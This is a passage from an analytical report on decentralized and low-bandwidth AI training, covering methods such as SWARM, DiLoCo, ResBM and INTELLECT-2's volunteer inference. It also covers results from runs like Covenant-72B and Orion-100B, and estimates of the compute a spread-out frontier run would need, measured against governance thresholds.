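Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) observed in *SWARM Parallelism* that machines do more computation per byte sent when the model is larger, which they call the square-cube law. Suppose each stage multiplies an n × n table of data by an n × n table of weights. This takes about n³ multiplications but produces only n² numbers to send. Doubling n makes the computation take eight times as long and the transfer four times as long, so the machine has twice as much time to send each number. In a language model with texts of fixed length, doubling the width of the vectors quadruples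 the computation and doubles the traffic, so the ratio of computation to traffic also doubles.

They tested this with Nvidia V100 cards joined by 500 Mbit/s links, and measured what share of the time the cards spent computing:

| Model | Vector width | Busy, no added delay | Busy, 100 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base size, one layer per card | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| "xxlarge", one layer per card | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
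| GPT-3 size, one layer per card | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |
| Three layers per card, activations in 8 bits | 4,096 | 90% | 72% |

A round trip between continents typically takes 100 milliseconds, so V100 cards on different continents could train layers as wide as GPT-3's and still spend more than half their time computing. However, the V100 dates from 2017, and a faster card needs a faster link to spend the same share of its time computing, because it finishes its computation sooner.

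### Rerouting around lost machines

A fixed chain of volunteers' machines would run at the speed of the slowest one and stop whenever one disconnected. SWARM, built by Ryabinin and colleagues, assigns several machines to every stage and chooses a new route for each microbatch. Coordinating programs called trainers, which need no graphics card, track how quickly each machine returns its work. A machine that takes half as long as another receives twice as many microbatches. If a machine doesn't respond, the trainer stops using it for a while and sends the microbatch to another machine in the same stage. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working machine.

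Departures can still leave one stage short of machines, and that stage then slows down all the others. Every five minutes, SWARM compares the queues at the stages and moves a machine from the least busy stage to the busiest one. The machine downloads the current weights of its new stage from the machines already there. In simulations based on 32 hours of real arrivals and departures, these moves kept the pipeline at 96% of the best possible speed. Without them, the average was 83%, and the speed had fallen to 45% by the last hour.

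The main test ran for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud machines that the provider could reclaim at any time, each with one low-powered T4 card. The model learned about as well per step as one trained normally on 128 much faster A100 cards. But its layers shared their weights, so it had only 1 billion distinct weights while doing as much computing as a 13-billion-weight model. The T4 cards reached 92% of their ideal speed with this design and only 46% with ordinary layers.

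Machines in the same stage are replicas of one another, so they also have to keep their weights in agreement. In Pluralis's first public run, Snewin found that this often failed, and some machines averaged with only 10% of their peers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's newer system, which borrows the main idea of local SGD. Each machine updates its own weights, and every 20 steps the machines in a stage average a different 5% of the weights in the background. For its first 400 steps, a machine that joins with outdated weights only receives updates. It then processes real data for another 100 steps before its results count.

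### Compressing activations to a small subspace

The methods that shrink pseudo-gradients work badly on activations. In SparseLoCo, a replica can add what it left out of one message to a later one. This doesn't work for activations, because the next message concerns a different text. Errors in activations also carry into the layers that follow, and *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the paper's tests at 100-fold compression, neither sending only the largest entries nor using standard low-rank approximation produced a model that learned.

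Pluralis first published its solution as Protocol Models. The method restricts what the layers can produce so that a short message can describe their output exactly. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum that passes from layer to layer. The sum has 4,096 entries, but if every layer's output must be a combination of the same 40 directions, 40 numbers are enough to describe everything the layers add to it. Similarly, a point on a sheet of paper needs only two coordinates, although the room around it has three dimensions.

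Let x be the layers' contribution to the sum, a vector of d numbers, and let U be a d × k matrix whose columns are the permitted directions. The columns are perpendicular to each other and have length one. The sender transmits the k numbers z = xU, and the receiver recovers x exactly as zUᵀ. With d = 4,096 and k = 40, the message is about 100 times shorter than x. The same U compresses the activation gradients on the way back.

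Each token's starting vector does not fit into the 40 directions, so every machine stores a fixed table of these vectors. The sender subtracts the token's starting vector, and the receiver adds it back. A modified version of AdamW keeps the weights within the permitted directions, which shift slightly every 500 steps.

Ramasinghe and colleagues expected the restriction to do little harm because they had found that the relevant weights come to rely on few directions even in ordinary training. Their experiments supported this. A model with 2 billion weights processed 592 tokens per second over 80 Mbit/s links with compression, 36 over the same links without it, and 603 over 100 Gbit/s links. After 12 hours, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 23.01 over the slow links with compression and 23.08 over the fast links. An 8-billion-weight model spread over 64 cards in North America, Europe and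 Asia trained as quickly as it did within a single cloud region. Without compression, training was 13 times slower.

Pluralis calls the compression lossless, which is true of each message. The restricted model may still learn less than an unrestricted one would.

### ResBM and the cost of compression

*ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative from the company Macrocosmos that leaves the layers unrestricted and compresses only where one stage meets the next. A small network called an encoder compresses the output of the stage's last layer, and a decoder on the next machine expands it. Both are trained along with the rest of the model. SWARM had a similar option, but it passed the entire running sum through the encoder, and at 100-fold compression with eight stages the model barely learned. ResBM instead lets part of the sum bypass the encoder. At 100-fold compression,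 it adds the encoder's output to the first 40 of the sum's 4,096 entries and sends the resulting 40 numbers. The next stage carries these forward unchanged alongside the decoded version.

The company used a milder setting, 64-fold compression, in its Orion-100B run. According to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, this reduced each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. On a 100 Mbit/s line, that would cut the sending time from 11 seconds to about 0.18. Cruz describes ResBM as lossless too, but the tests by Aboudib and colleagues contradict this.

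One experiment compared ResBM, Pluralis's method and uncompressed training, with the two compressed methods limited to 80 Mbit/s links. In models with 2 to 3.5 billion weights and at least eight stages, ResBM's loss settled 0.24 to 0.30 above that of uncompressed training. The gap for Pluralis's method grew during training and reached 0.40 to 0.45. A second experiment used the layout of a Pluralis model with 8 billion weights and seven stages, five of them small enough for a 24-gigabyte card. After 11 billion tokens, the gap was 0.15 for ResBM, which means about 16% higher perplexity, and 0.19 for Pluralis's method. By comparison, SparseLoCo's loss came within 0.01 of that of ordinary training.

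Ramasinghe and colleagues had found no such penalty, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Aboudib and colleagues point to the short training runs in the earlier work, but one of its models, with 640 million weights, was trained on 12 billion tokens and still slightly outperformed its uncompressed counterpart. Macrocosmos's result calls for some caution because the company competes with Pluralis and ran each configuration only once. But its researchers also report a penalty for their own method, and they had no commercial reason to invent one. Extreme compression therefore probably reduces quality somewhat, at least for models with billions of weights.

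This drawback matters most for the smallest machines. ResBM's loss rose with the number of stages, and Aboudib and colleagues tested no more than 16. A model with 100 billion weights would need about 100 stages if each card held a billion. Slow home connections are another obstacle. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a participant in their system needs 113 to 186 Mbit/s in the worst case, even after compression, whereas Aboudib and colleagues put typical home upload speeds at about 60 Mbit/s. Many participants in Pluralis's first run contributed with less than 100 Mbit/s, so machines with slower connections can take part, but failures are more likely.

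### Reinforcement learning needs much less coordination

Developers can split reinforcement learning into two jobs. Many machines generate answers to problems, and a few use the graded answers to update the weights. The machines that generate answers don't need to communicate with each other. They receive new weights from time to time and send back text.

Small machines can generate answers with slightly outdated weights, because an answer from a recent version of the model still shows which kinds of reasoning succeed. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model's rewards rose just as quickly with answers from weights up to four updates old as with answers from the current weights.

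In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers' machines generated the answers, and a central cluster controlled by the company updated the weights. Each round used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 mathematics or programming problems. The cluster compared the 16 answers to each problem and made the successful ones more likely.

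Relay servers then sent the new weights, 62 gigabytes in all, to the volunteers, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 Mbit/s. The volunteers' answers were far smaller. Even at 10,000 tokens each and four bytes per token, 4,096 answers come to only about 160 megabytes. In the main experiment with shorter answers, enough answers had arrived and passed checks 22 minutes after the weights went out. The cluster also needed about 22 minutes for its own part of a round. Because the volunteers worked with weights at least two updates old, the cluster could do its part while weights were being sent and answers were being produced and checked, so it spent very little time waiting.

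Volunteers in an open run could also save computation by using a smaller model or cutting answers short. To detect this, each machine sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with its answers. The company's validators recomputed a random sample to see whether the fingerprints matched. Checking a finished answer can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the answer's tokens at once.

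The resulting model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. On a mathematics competition, it scored 78.8 on the 2024 problems, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, and 64.9 on the 2025 problems, compared with 64.8. Its score on a programming test rose from 66.1 to 67.8, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already undergone. The run is good evidence that the division of labor works, but it doesn't show that volunteers can add a large new capability to a model.

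Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the weights, so roughly 82% of the computing happened outside the central cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to grow as models work on harder problems. If all 16 answers to a problem fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them, and the machines have to generate more. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of cases, so most of the answers would be useless for training.

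The machines that generate answers also need less memory, because they store the weights but not the optimizer's running averages. INTELLECT-2's 62 gigabytes of weights would still need at least three 24-gigabyte gaming cards, but other hardware also works. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which Apple computers on ordinary internet connections generate the answers and an Nvidia B200 chip updates the weights.

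If developers spend a growing share of their computing on reinforcement learning, more of training can take place on scattered machines without fast links. If a post-training run of 10^24 FLOP were split as in INTELLECT-2, the central cluster would do about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. 100 H100s could complete that in just under two months, running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. The full run would be ten times the limit on post-training in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. The operator would need a capable model to start from, but could download one instead of pretraining it, as Prime Intellect did.

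## What have decentralized runs achieved so far?

Most public runs so far have attempted pretraining, which is harder to spread over distant machines than reinforcement learning. The largest decentralized run with known figures produced Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026. Training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 72 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens). That is roughly half the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban a run, and a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

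The same formula gives the other FLOP figures below. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Who could join | Hardware per participant | Link speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants | 8 H100s | – | Finished model, modest scores |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | – | – | Scores below INTELLECT-1 |
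| Node0-7.5B (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Anyone | One 16-gigabyte gaming card or better | Often below 100 Mbit/s | Test of the system |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone | 8 B200s or more | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up as reported; probably about 4 Gbit/s down | Close to Llama 2 70B |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone | Mostly single gaming cards | Up to 113–186 Mbit/s needed | Full-length run |
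| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | Nobody outside the company | One A100 | 856 Mbit/s up, 1,322 down | Test of the system |
| Teutonic-I (August 2026) | 8.6 billion | – | – | Anyone | Participant's choice | No joint training | High scores, poorly documented |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Anyone | – | – | Test of the system |

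### The early runs

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on machines in five countries on three continents. The run used up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s. Using DiLoCo, the machines made 100 inner steps in about 38 minutes and then exchanged 8-bit pseudo-gradients. With 14 machines, an exchange took 8.3 minutes on average, according to *Covenant-72B*, so the chips spent about 82% of their time computing. When all the machines were in the United States, the share was 96%.

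It is hard to tell how much the method reduced INTELLECT-1's quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the model is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained around the same time with a similar amount of compute. That would mean little or no loss of quality. But Meta's Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model trained in a data center with about 40% more compute, beat INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests that Covenant AI ran. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Llama 2 7B scored 41.7% and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%.

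The company Nous Research trained Consilience 40B in 2025 with DeMo, over a network called Psyche. The model took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. Psyche can also send only the plus or minus sign of each selected wave pattern. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* reports that the signs alone carried enough information, and that sending only the signs cut messages to less than a third of their size.

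The cause could be the compression, the training data or the choice of an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and the scores alone can't show which. Nous Research treated the run as a trial, writing in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run had verified training over internet connections at this size and that the company was now moving "from provability to performance".

### How the Covenant-72B run worked

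Covenant AI dropped the approval requirement, so anyone who supplied at least eight B200s, the Nvidia generation after the H100, could join as a peer. Each peer split one replica across its chips and trained it with SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest entries of each pseudo-gradient. A peer never needed AdamW's running averages and its error-feedback buffer at the same time, so to save chip memory it moved the averages off the chips while updating the buffer and moved them back for the next round.

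In each round, the peers computed for a fixed 20 minutes, enough for 30 inner steps. Each peer picked the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries in its pseudo-gradient and encoded each one with two bits for its value and 12 bits for its position. This made the message 146 times smaller than a full 32-bit pseudo-gradient. The peers uploaded their messages to storage at Cloudflare, a commercial cloud company, and a validator program chose which ones to use. All peers downloaded the chosen messages and took the same outer step. *Covenant-72B* reports an average exchange time of 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing.

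The reported speed limits, 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, don't fit that figure. Each message has 1.1 billion values at 14 bits each, or about 2 gigabytes. In a round with 20 contributors, every peer has to download the other 19 messages, which takes about ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. One possible explanation is that the limits apply to each of a peer's eight chips, so that a peer could download at 4 Gbit/s and finish in about 75 seconds. If the limits applied to the whole peer, it would spend more than a third of its time waiting. The difference matters because a 4 Gbit/s connection is ordinary in a data center but rare in a home.

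Since anyone could join, the run needed protection against peers who sent junk or copied other people's work. The validator used a scoring system called Gauntlet. In every round it sampled some peers and measured the model's loss on a little text before and after applying each peer's update. It also compared the update's effect on text assigned to that peer with its effect on other text. An honest peer's update should help most with the assigned text, so a peer whose update helped more with other text received a negative score. Gauntlet also rescaled the updates so that nobody could dominate the average by sending a huge one.

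At most 20 peers could contribute to each outer step. On average, 24.4 peers were active and 16.9 contributed per step. At least 70 took part over the whole run. The 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP counts only the computation that went into the model. If all active peers computed at the same rate, they performed about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Participation was lower than planned, and the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its target number of tokens.

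Anyone could join the run, but taking part was expensive. With 17 contributing peers, each round processed about 200 million tokens, so the run needed about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days without interruptions. Cruz, who works on a competing system, puts the price of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour. At that price, one peer would have paid about $97,000 for the whole period, before any reward from Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted the run.

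### How good Covenant-72B is

Covenant AI compared its model with the two earlier decentralized models and with Llama 2 70B and K2, two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers. K2 has 65 billion weights and comes from the open-source project LLM360. The scores are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before any fine-tuning for conversation.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
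|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 0.6 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (applied science facts) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
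| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B used 57% as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and beat it on two tests and lost on five. Against K2, which is closer in compute, it won three and lost four. Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model on conversations, separately from the decentralized run. The fine-tuned version scored 26.3 on competition mathematics problems, compared with 10.7 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 19.1 for the chat version of K2. On difficult reasoning tasks it scored 55.0, behind Llama's 63.2 and K2's 69.8.

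These results rule out a severe loss of quality but not a small one, because the models were also trained on different data. Covenant AI suspects that its lower scores come from the data, not the method. Data could also explain its higher scores, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and developers have since become much better at filtering web text. Covenant AI also finished pretraining on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a quarter of it instructions with answers. Isolating the effect of the method would require training the same model on the same text in one data center, which at this size would cost as much as the run itself.

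In *ImportAI 449* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it seemed a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

### Orion-100B

Every Covenant peer had to hold the whole model, which kept out anyone whose machine was too small. Macrocosmos tried to remove this limit with pipeline parallelism. In mid-2026 it split a model with 100 billion weights into 16 stages and ran each stage on one A100, a data-center chip from 2020 with 80 gigabytes of memory. It ran three copies of the pipeline, using 48 chips in five data centers in the United States. ResBM compressed the traffic between the stages.

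Cruz reports that the chips averaged 30.8% of their peak speed while training, about 65% of what they would achieve side by side with fast wiring. That second figure rose to 82% in the best six hours, when no machine left or joined. But the system also had to stop regularly to bring the three copies of each stage back into agreement. On average, it trained for 100 minutes, making about ten inner steps, and then spent 22 minutes synchronizing. The 65% appears to leave out these pauses. With them included, the run was closer to half the speed of a data center.

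Much of that lost time looks avoidable. Macrocosmos chose short rounds to keep training stable, and it sent the weight updates uncompressed because nobody had studied how ResBM would interact with compression methods such as SparseLoCo. Cruz calculates that rounds of 100 inner steps would raise the share of time spent training from 82% to 98%.

The Orion-100B run ended after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of cost. Covenant-72B was trained on a thousand times as many tokens, so Orion-100B is far from a finished model. At the reported speed of 9,000 tokens per second, its 48 chips would need almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did, even without pauses. Cruz calls the run a test of viability, and it passed that test, since the loss fell steadily and a model of this size trained across 16 separate machines. The run can't show whether ResBM's penalty, which Aboudib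 and colleagues measured in much smaller models, would grow or shrink over a full run.

Orion-100B was also not a decentralized run, because Macrocosmos obtained all 48 chips itself from several providers. The company still lists work with untrusted participants as a next step. It had tried this once, in June 2025, when it opened a run of a 15-billion-weight model to the public, but the system collapsed almost immediately under overload and deliberate attacks. The company then spent most of a year on small models.

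Cruz also argues that the approach is cheap. Sixteen A100s cost about $20 an hour, against $50 for a Covenant peer's eight B200s, and one participant could join for $1.25 an hour. Pipeline parallelism therefore makes it cheaper to join a run, but it doesn't necessarily make the whole run cheaper. The eight B200s have more than three times the peak speed of the 16 A100s, so each operation costs more on the older chips.

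### Since Covenant-72B

Covenant AI left Bittensor soon after finishing its model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes the Bittensor founder known as Const as saying that Covenant AI's replacement, Teutonic, would "train 1 Trillion" weights. But the model that followed in August 2026 had 8.6 billion.

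Teutonic is a contest in which participants download the current best model, train it however they like on their own machines and submit the result. If the submission predicts a sample of text better by a set margin, it replaces the current best model. Over 70 days there were 2,163 of these comparisons and 203 replacements, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Participants never have to train together, so the speed of their connections hardly matters. But each needs hardware that can train the whole model alone, and the work put into losing submissions is discarded.

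The final model scored surprisingly well, averaging 62.3% on 11 tests, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which is more than eight times its size. It scored 75.3% on MMLU. These scores are less trustworthy than Covenant's because the project has not named its 12 datasets or said whether they included the test questions. Participants could also train on any text they chose, including answers written by stronger models. No one has a record of the total compute, which would be a problem for a rule based on training FLOP.

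Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that the developer Jon Durbin demonstrated training a 176-billion-weight model on four machines linked by the internet, but the report doesn't include the number of tokens or any test scores. In September, Pluralis trained its largest model yet, with 13 billion weights. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists the run as a test of new software. It used 62 billion tokens and about a hundredth of the FLOP used to train Covenant-72B.

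### Runs by a single operator

A company that owns or rents whole data centers has an easier task, because it can pay for fast links, choose identical chips and trust every machine. In 2025 NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 chips split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. A message took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back. The run was over 96% as fast as it would have been with the same number of chips in one building.

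NVIDIA did this without a low-communication method such as DiLoCo. The replicas still combined their gradients at every step, so splitting the run could slow training but not make the model worse. The chips at each site first added up their gradients, which left each chip with one slice of the total. Each chip then exchanged only its slice with the other site, and the chips within each site shared the combined slices with each other. The software sent the data in small pieces while the chips kept computing.

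Google had already used a similar arrangement for Gemini. In *Multicluster training*, Lockwood describes groups of 4,096 of Google's TPU chips, each holding one replica of the model, linked within and across data centers and synchronized at every step. Low-communication methods become more useful as links get longer or slower, as in the 12-billion-weight run that Google DeepMind spread over four regions of the United States. In November 2026, the company Core Automation trained a model with roughly 32 billion weights at sites 9,000 miles apart. Light in a glass fiber takes about 145 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, seven times the delay between NVIDIA's two sites.

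Even companies that promote decentralized training don't always use it. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to its two decentralized models, in a central cluster. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to train centrally too, because they can afford to build more efficient data centers.

### Home computers and rented chips

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the two decentralized runs with the most useful documentation, both used data-center hardware in sets of eight chips, which few individuals own. The runs were decentralized in who supplied the machines and how the machines communicated.

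Pluralis has done the most to use ordinary computers for training. Its first public run, Node0, accepted gaming cards with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, according to the project page *node0*. Avraham and colleagues report that in 2026 Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days with 330 contributed machines, most of them with gaming cards. That run is the best evidence that home hardware can take part in a full-length pretraining run.

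However, the contributors supplied only a small part of the computing power. At one point in the run, Pluralis's public dashboard showed a total peak speed of 28,420 trillion FLOP per second, about as much as 29 H100s. Machines operated by Pluralis provided 92% of it. The remaining 8% equals little more than two H100s, and some of that came from rented cloud machines, which contributors may also use. The split in this single snapshot could be unrepresentative, but the total is plausible because it would be enough to process about 420 billion tokens in 40 days, not far from the 500 billion of the whole run. For each unit of peak speed, the network processed 63% as many tokens as an ordinary eight-chip server.

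Macrocosmos has also opened its system to home users through Train at Home, an app for Apple computers. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes 128 strangers' machines joining one run within minutes. Cruz writes that Train at Home could handle a 100-billion-weight model in theory, but that making the model train fast enough and learn well enough would take more work.

Home computers look more useful for post-training. Pluralis notes that generating answers often takes more than 90% of the time in reinforcement learning, and that Apple computers suit this work because their processors can use all of the machine's memory.

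## How much computing power would a spread-out frontier run need, and who could supply it?

The largest training run of known size produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. A decentralized network would need more than a thousand times Covenant's computing to match it, because DiLoCo and similar methods become less efficient as the number of replicas grows.

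### What extra replicas cost

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how DiLoCo's results change with model size and the number of replicas. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, and searched for the best settings for each. They used the trends to predict good settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights. Every model got 20 training tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of compute, and the replicas synchronized every 30 steps.

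In DiLoCo's 2023 experiments, each additional worker brought additional data. Here the total number of tokens stayed the same, and the replicas divided each batch between them. The comparison therefore shows the effect of splitting a fixed amount of work. The percentages below give the change in loss relative to ordinary data-parallel training.

| Weights | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
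|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Even with one replica, and so nothing to exchange, DiLoCo slightly beats ordinary training because the outer momentum helps by itself. Each further replica raises the loss, but by less in larger models. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. The results for the two largest models only partly support this, because the gap in loss between the two methods stopped shrinking. With four replicas, it was 0.26% at 2.4 billion weights, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The predicted settings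 may have been slightly off for these two models, and nobody trained either of them with eight replicas.

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, with N for the number of weights and M for the number of replicas:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

At 20 tokens per weight, a run takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. To keep the loss constant as M rises, N has to grow in proportion to M^(0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.118, and compute in proportion to M^0.236. Eight replicas would then need 1.6 times as much compute as one. Epoch AI reads the same results a little more favorably and equates the step from one node to eight with a 1.5-fold cut in compute. (A node here is a site that holds one replica.)

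The formula averages over small and large models. If the measured gaps with data-parallel training are converted in the same way, eight replicas need 2.2 times as much compute for a model with 35 million weights but only 1.25 times as much for one with 2.4 billion.

### From eight replicas to ten thousand

To estimate how much compute a much larger network would need, Epoch AI assumes that each eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the requirement by another 1.5. Ten thousand is about 8^4.43, so a run on 10,000 nodes would need 1.5^4.43, or about six, times as much compute as a centralized run of the same quality. With a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.5, it would need almost nine times as much.

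This estimate extrapolates from data on three doublings, from one replica to eight, to ten more. Later experiments suggest that each doubling raises the loss by more than the one before. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a model of 512 million weights with up to 64 replicas. Going from one replica to two raised the loss by 0.3%, and the next five doublings raised it by 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.5%. Under the formula of Charles and colleagues, each doubling would have raised it by 0.8%.

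In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026), a model of 512 million weights trained with AdamW and 64 replicas ended with a loss of 2.881. A model of 178 million weights reached 2.880 with ordinary training, using about an eighth as much compute. Splitting the work between 64 replicas therefore took about eight times as much compute to reach nearly the same loss, whereas Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of 1.5², or 2.25.

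Much of this damage seems to come from the way AdamW rescales gradients. When 64 replicas share a batch, each sees a small, noisy sample, and averaging 64 separately rescaled gradients gives a different result from rescaling their average. The usual explanation is that replicas drift apart between exchanges. Belilovsky and colleagues tested this by averaging the replicas after every step, which leaves them no time to drift, and the smaller model's loss still rose from 2.880 to 3.157 with 64 replicas.

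Using SPlus as the inner optimizer avoids most of this problem. SPlus rotates each gradient so that its entries vary almost independently, keeps only their signs and rotates the result back. With SPlus and 64 replicas, the 512-million-weight model reached 2.646, the same as AdamW with ordinary training. The best ordinary run, which used an optimizer called SOAP, is a stricter comparison and reached 2.563. Judging by SOAP's results at the two model sizes, the gap between the SPlus and SOAP runs is equivalent to about a factor of two in compute, close to Epoch AI's rule.

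Frontier models are also hundreds or thousands of times larger than the models tested, which should reduce the penalty, though nobody has measured by how much. If noise in small samples is the main problem, the number of tokens each replica gets per step matters more than the number of replicas. In the test with 64 replicas, each got about 31,000 tokens per step. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, which would give 10,000 replicas only 6,300 each. A future run with batches of a billion tokens would give each 100,000.

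Slow connections can add further losses. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate longer intervals between exchanges, but they tested intervals of at most 300 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that an interval of 1,000 steps did little harm to a model with 160 million weights but noticeable harm to models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Hiding the transfer time can also become harder with more replicas. *LACCO* (2026) tested a variant called Eager DiLoCo, in which each replica carries on with its own update while the others are still in transit. Its loss was almost the same as DiLoCo's with two replicas (2.946 against 2.941) but far higher with 16 (3.445 against 3.143). The paper's own method stayed within 1% of DiLoCo throughout.

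An operator can reduce the number of replicas by grouping machines into pipelines. Ten thousand machines in groups of ten make 1,000 replicas, for which Epoch AI's rule gives a factor just under four. But the machines in each group would have to compress the activations they exchange, and the ResBM experiments showed that this compression has drawbacks too.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) combines these effects in a simulator. In one scenario, 625 sites with 50 A100s each, linked at 100 Mbit/s, spend two years on a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024 (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP). They need 6.6 times as much computation as a single site would, while Epoch AI's rule gives 3.5 for 625 replicas. The sites' limited memory also forces them to train a smaller model on far more text than is efficient. The resulting model would only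 be as good as one from a well-planned central run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the sites would use about 20 times as much computation as that central run. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion weights, so this estimate is also a long extrapolation.

A factor of six is therefore a reasonable working figure for a very large model trained with a good optimizer at well-equipped sites. With AdamW, small sites and home connections, the factor is probably higher.

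### How many chips one run would take

A run the size of Grok 4's would need 58,000 H100s for 100 days at one site, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that an H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second. If spreading the run over 10,000 nodes took six times as much computing, it would need about 350,000 H100s for the same period, or 35 per node. At Rahman's price of about $50,000 per H100, including its share of servers and networking, the hardware would be worth $3 billion at one site and almost $18 billion across the nodes.

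A poorer operator could use fewer chips for longer, but the length of a useful run is limited. Chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow during a long run, so a rival who starts later can finish first with a better model. Rahman uses a formula from earlier work by Epoch AI, T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where T is the longest sensible duration in years and the three terms are the continuous growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Hardware performance per dollar currently grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, algorithmic efficiency by 3 and spending by 3.5. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, so T is about 0.375 years, or four and a half months. Two-year runs like the one in Rahman's scenario make sense only if regulation has greatly slowed progress.

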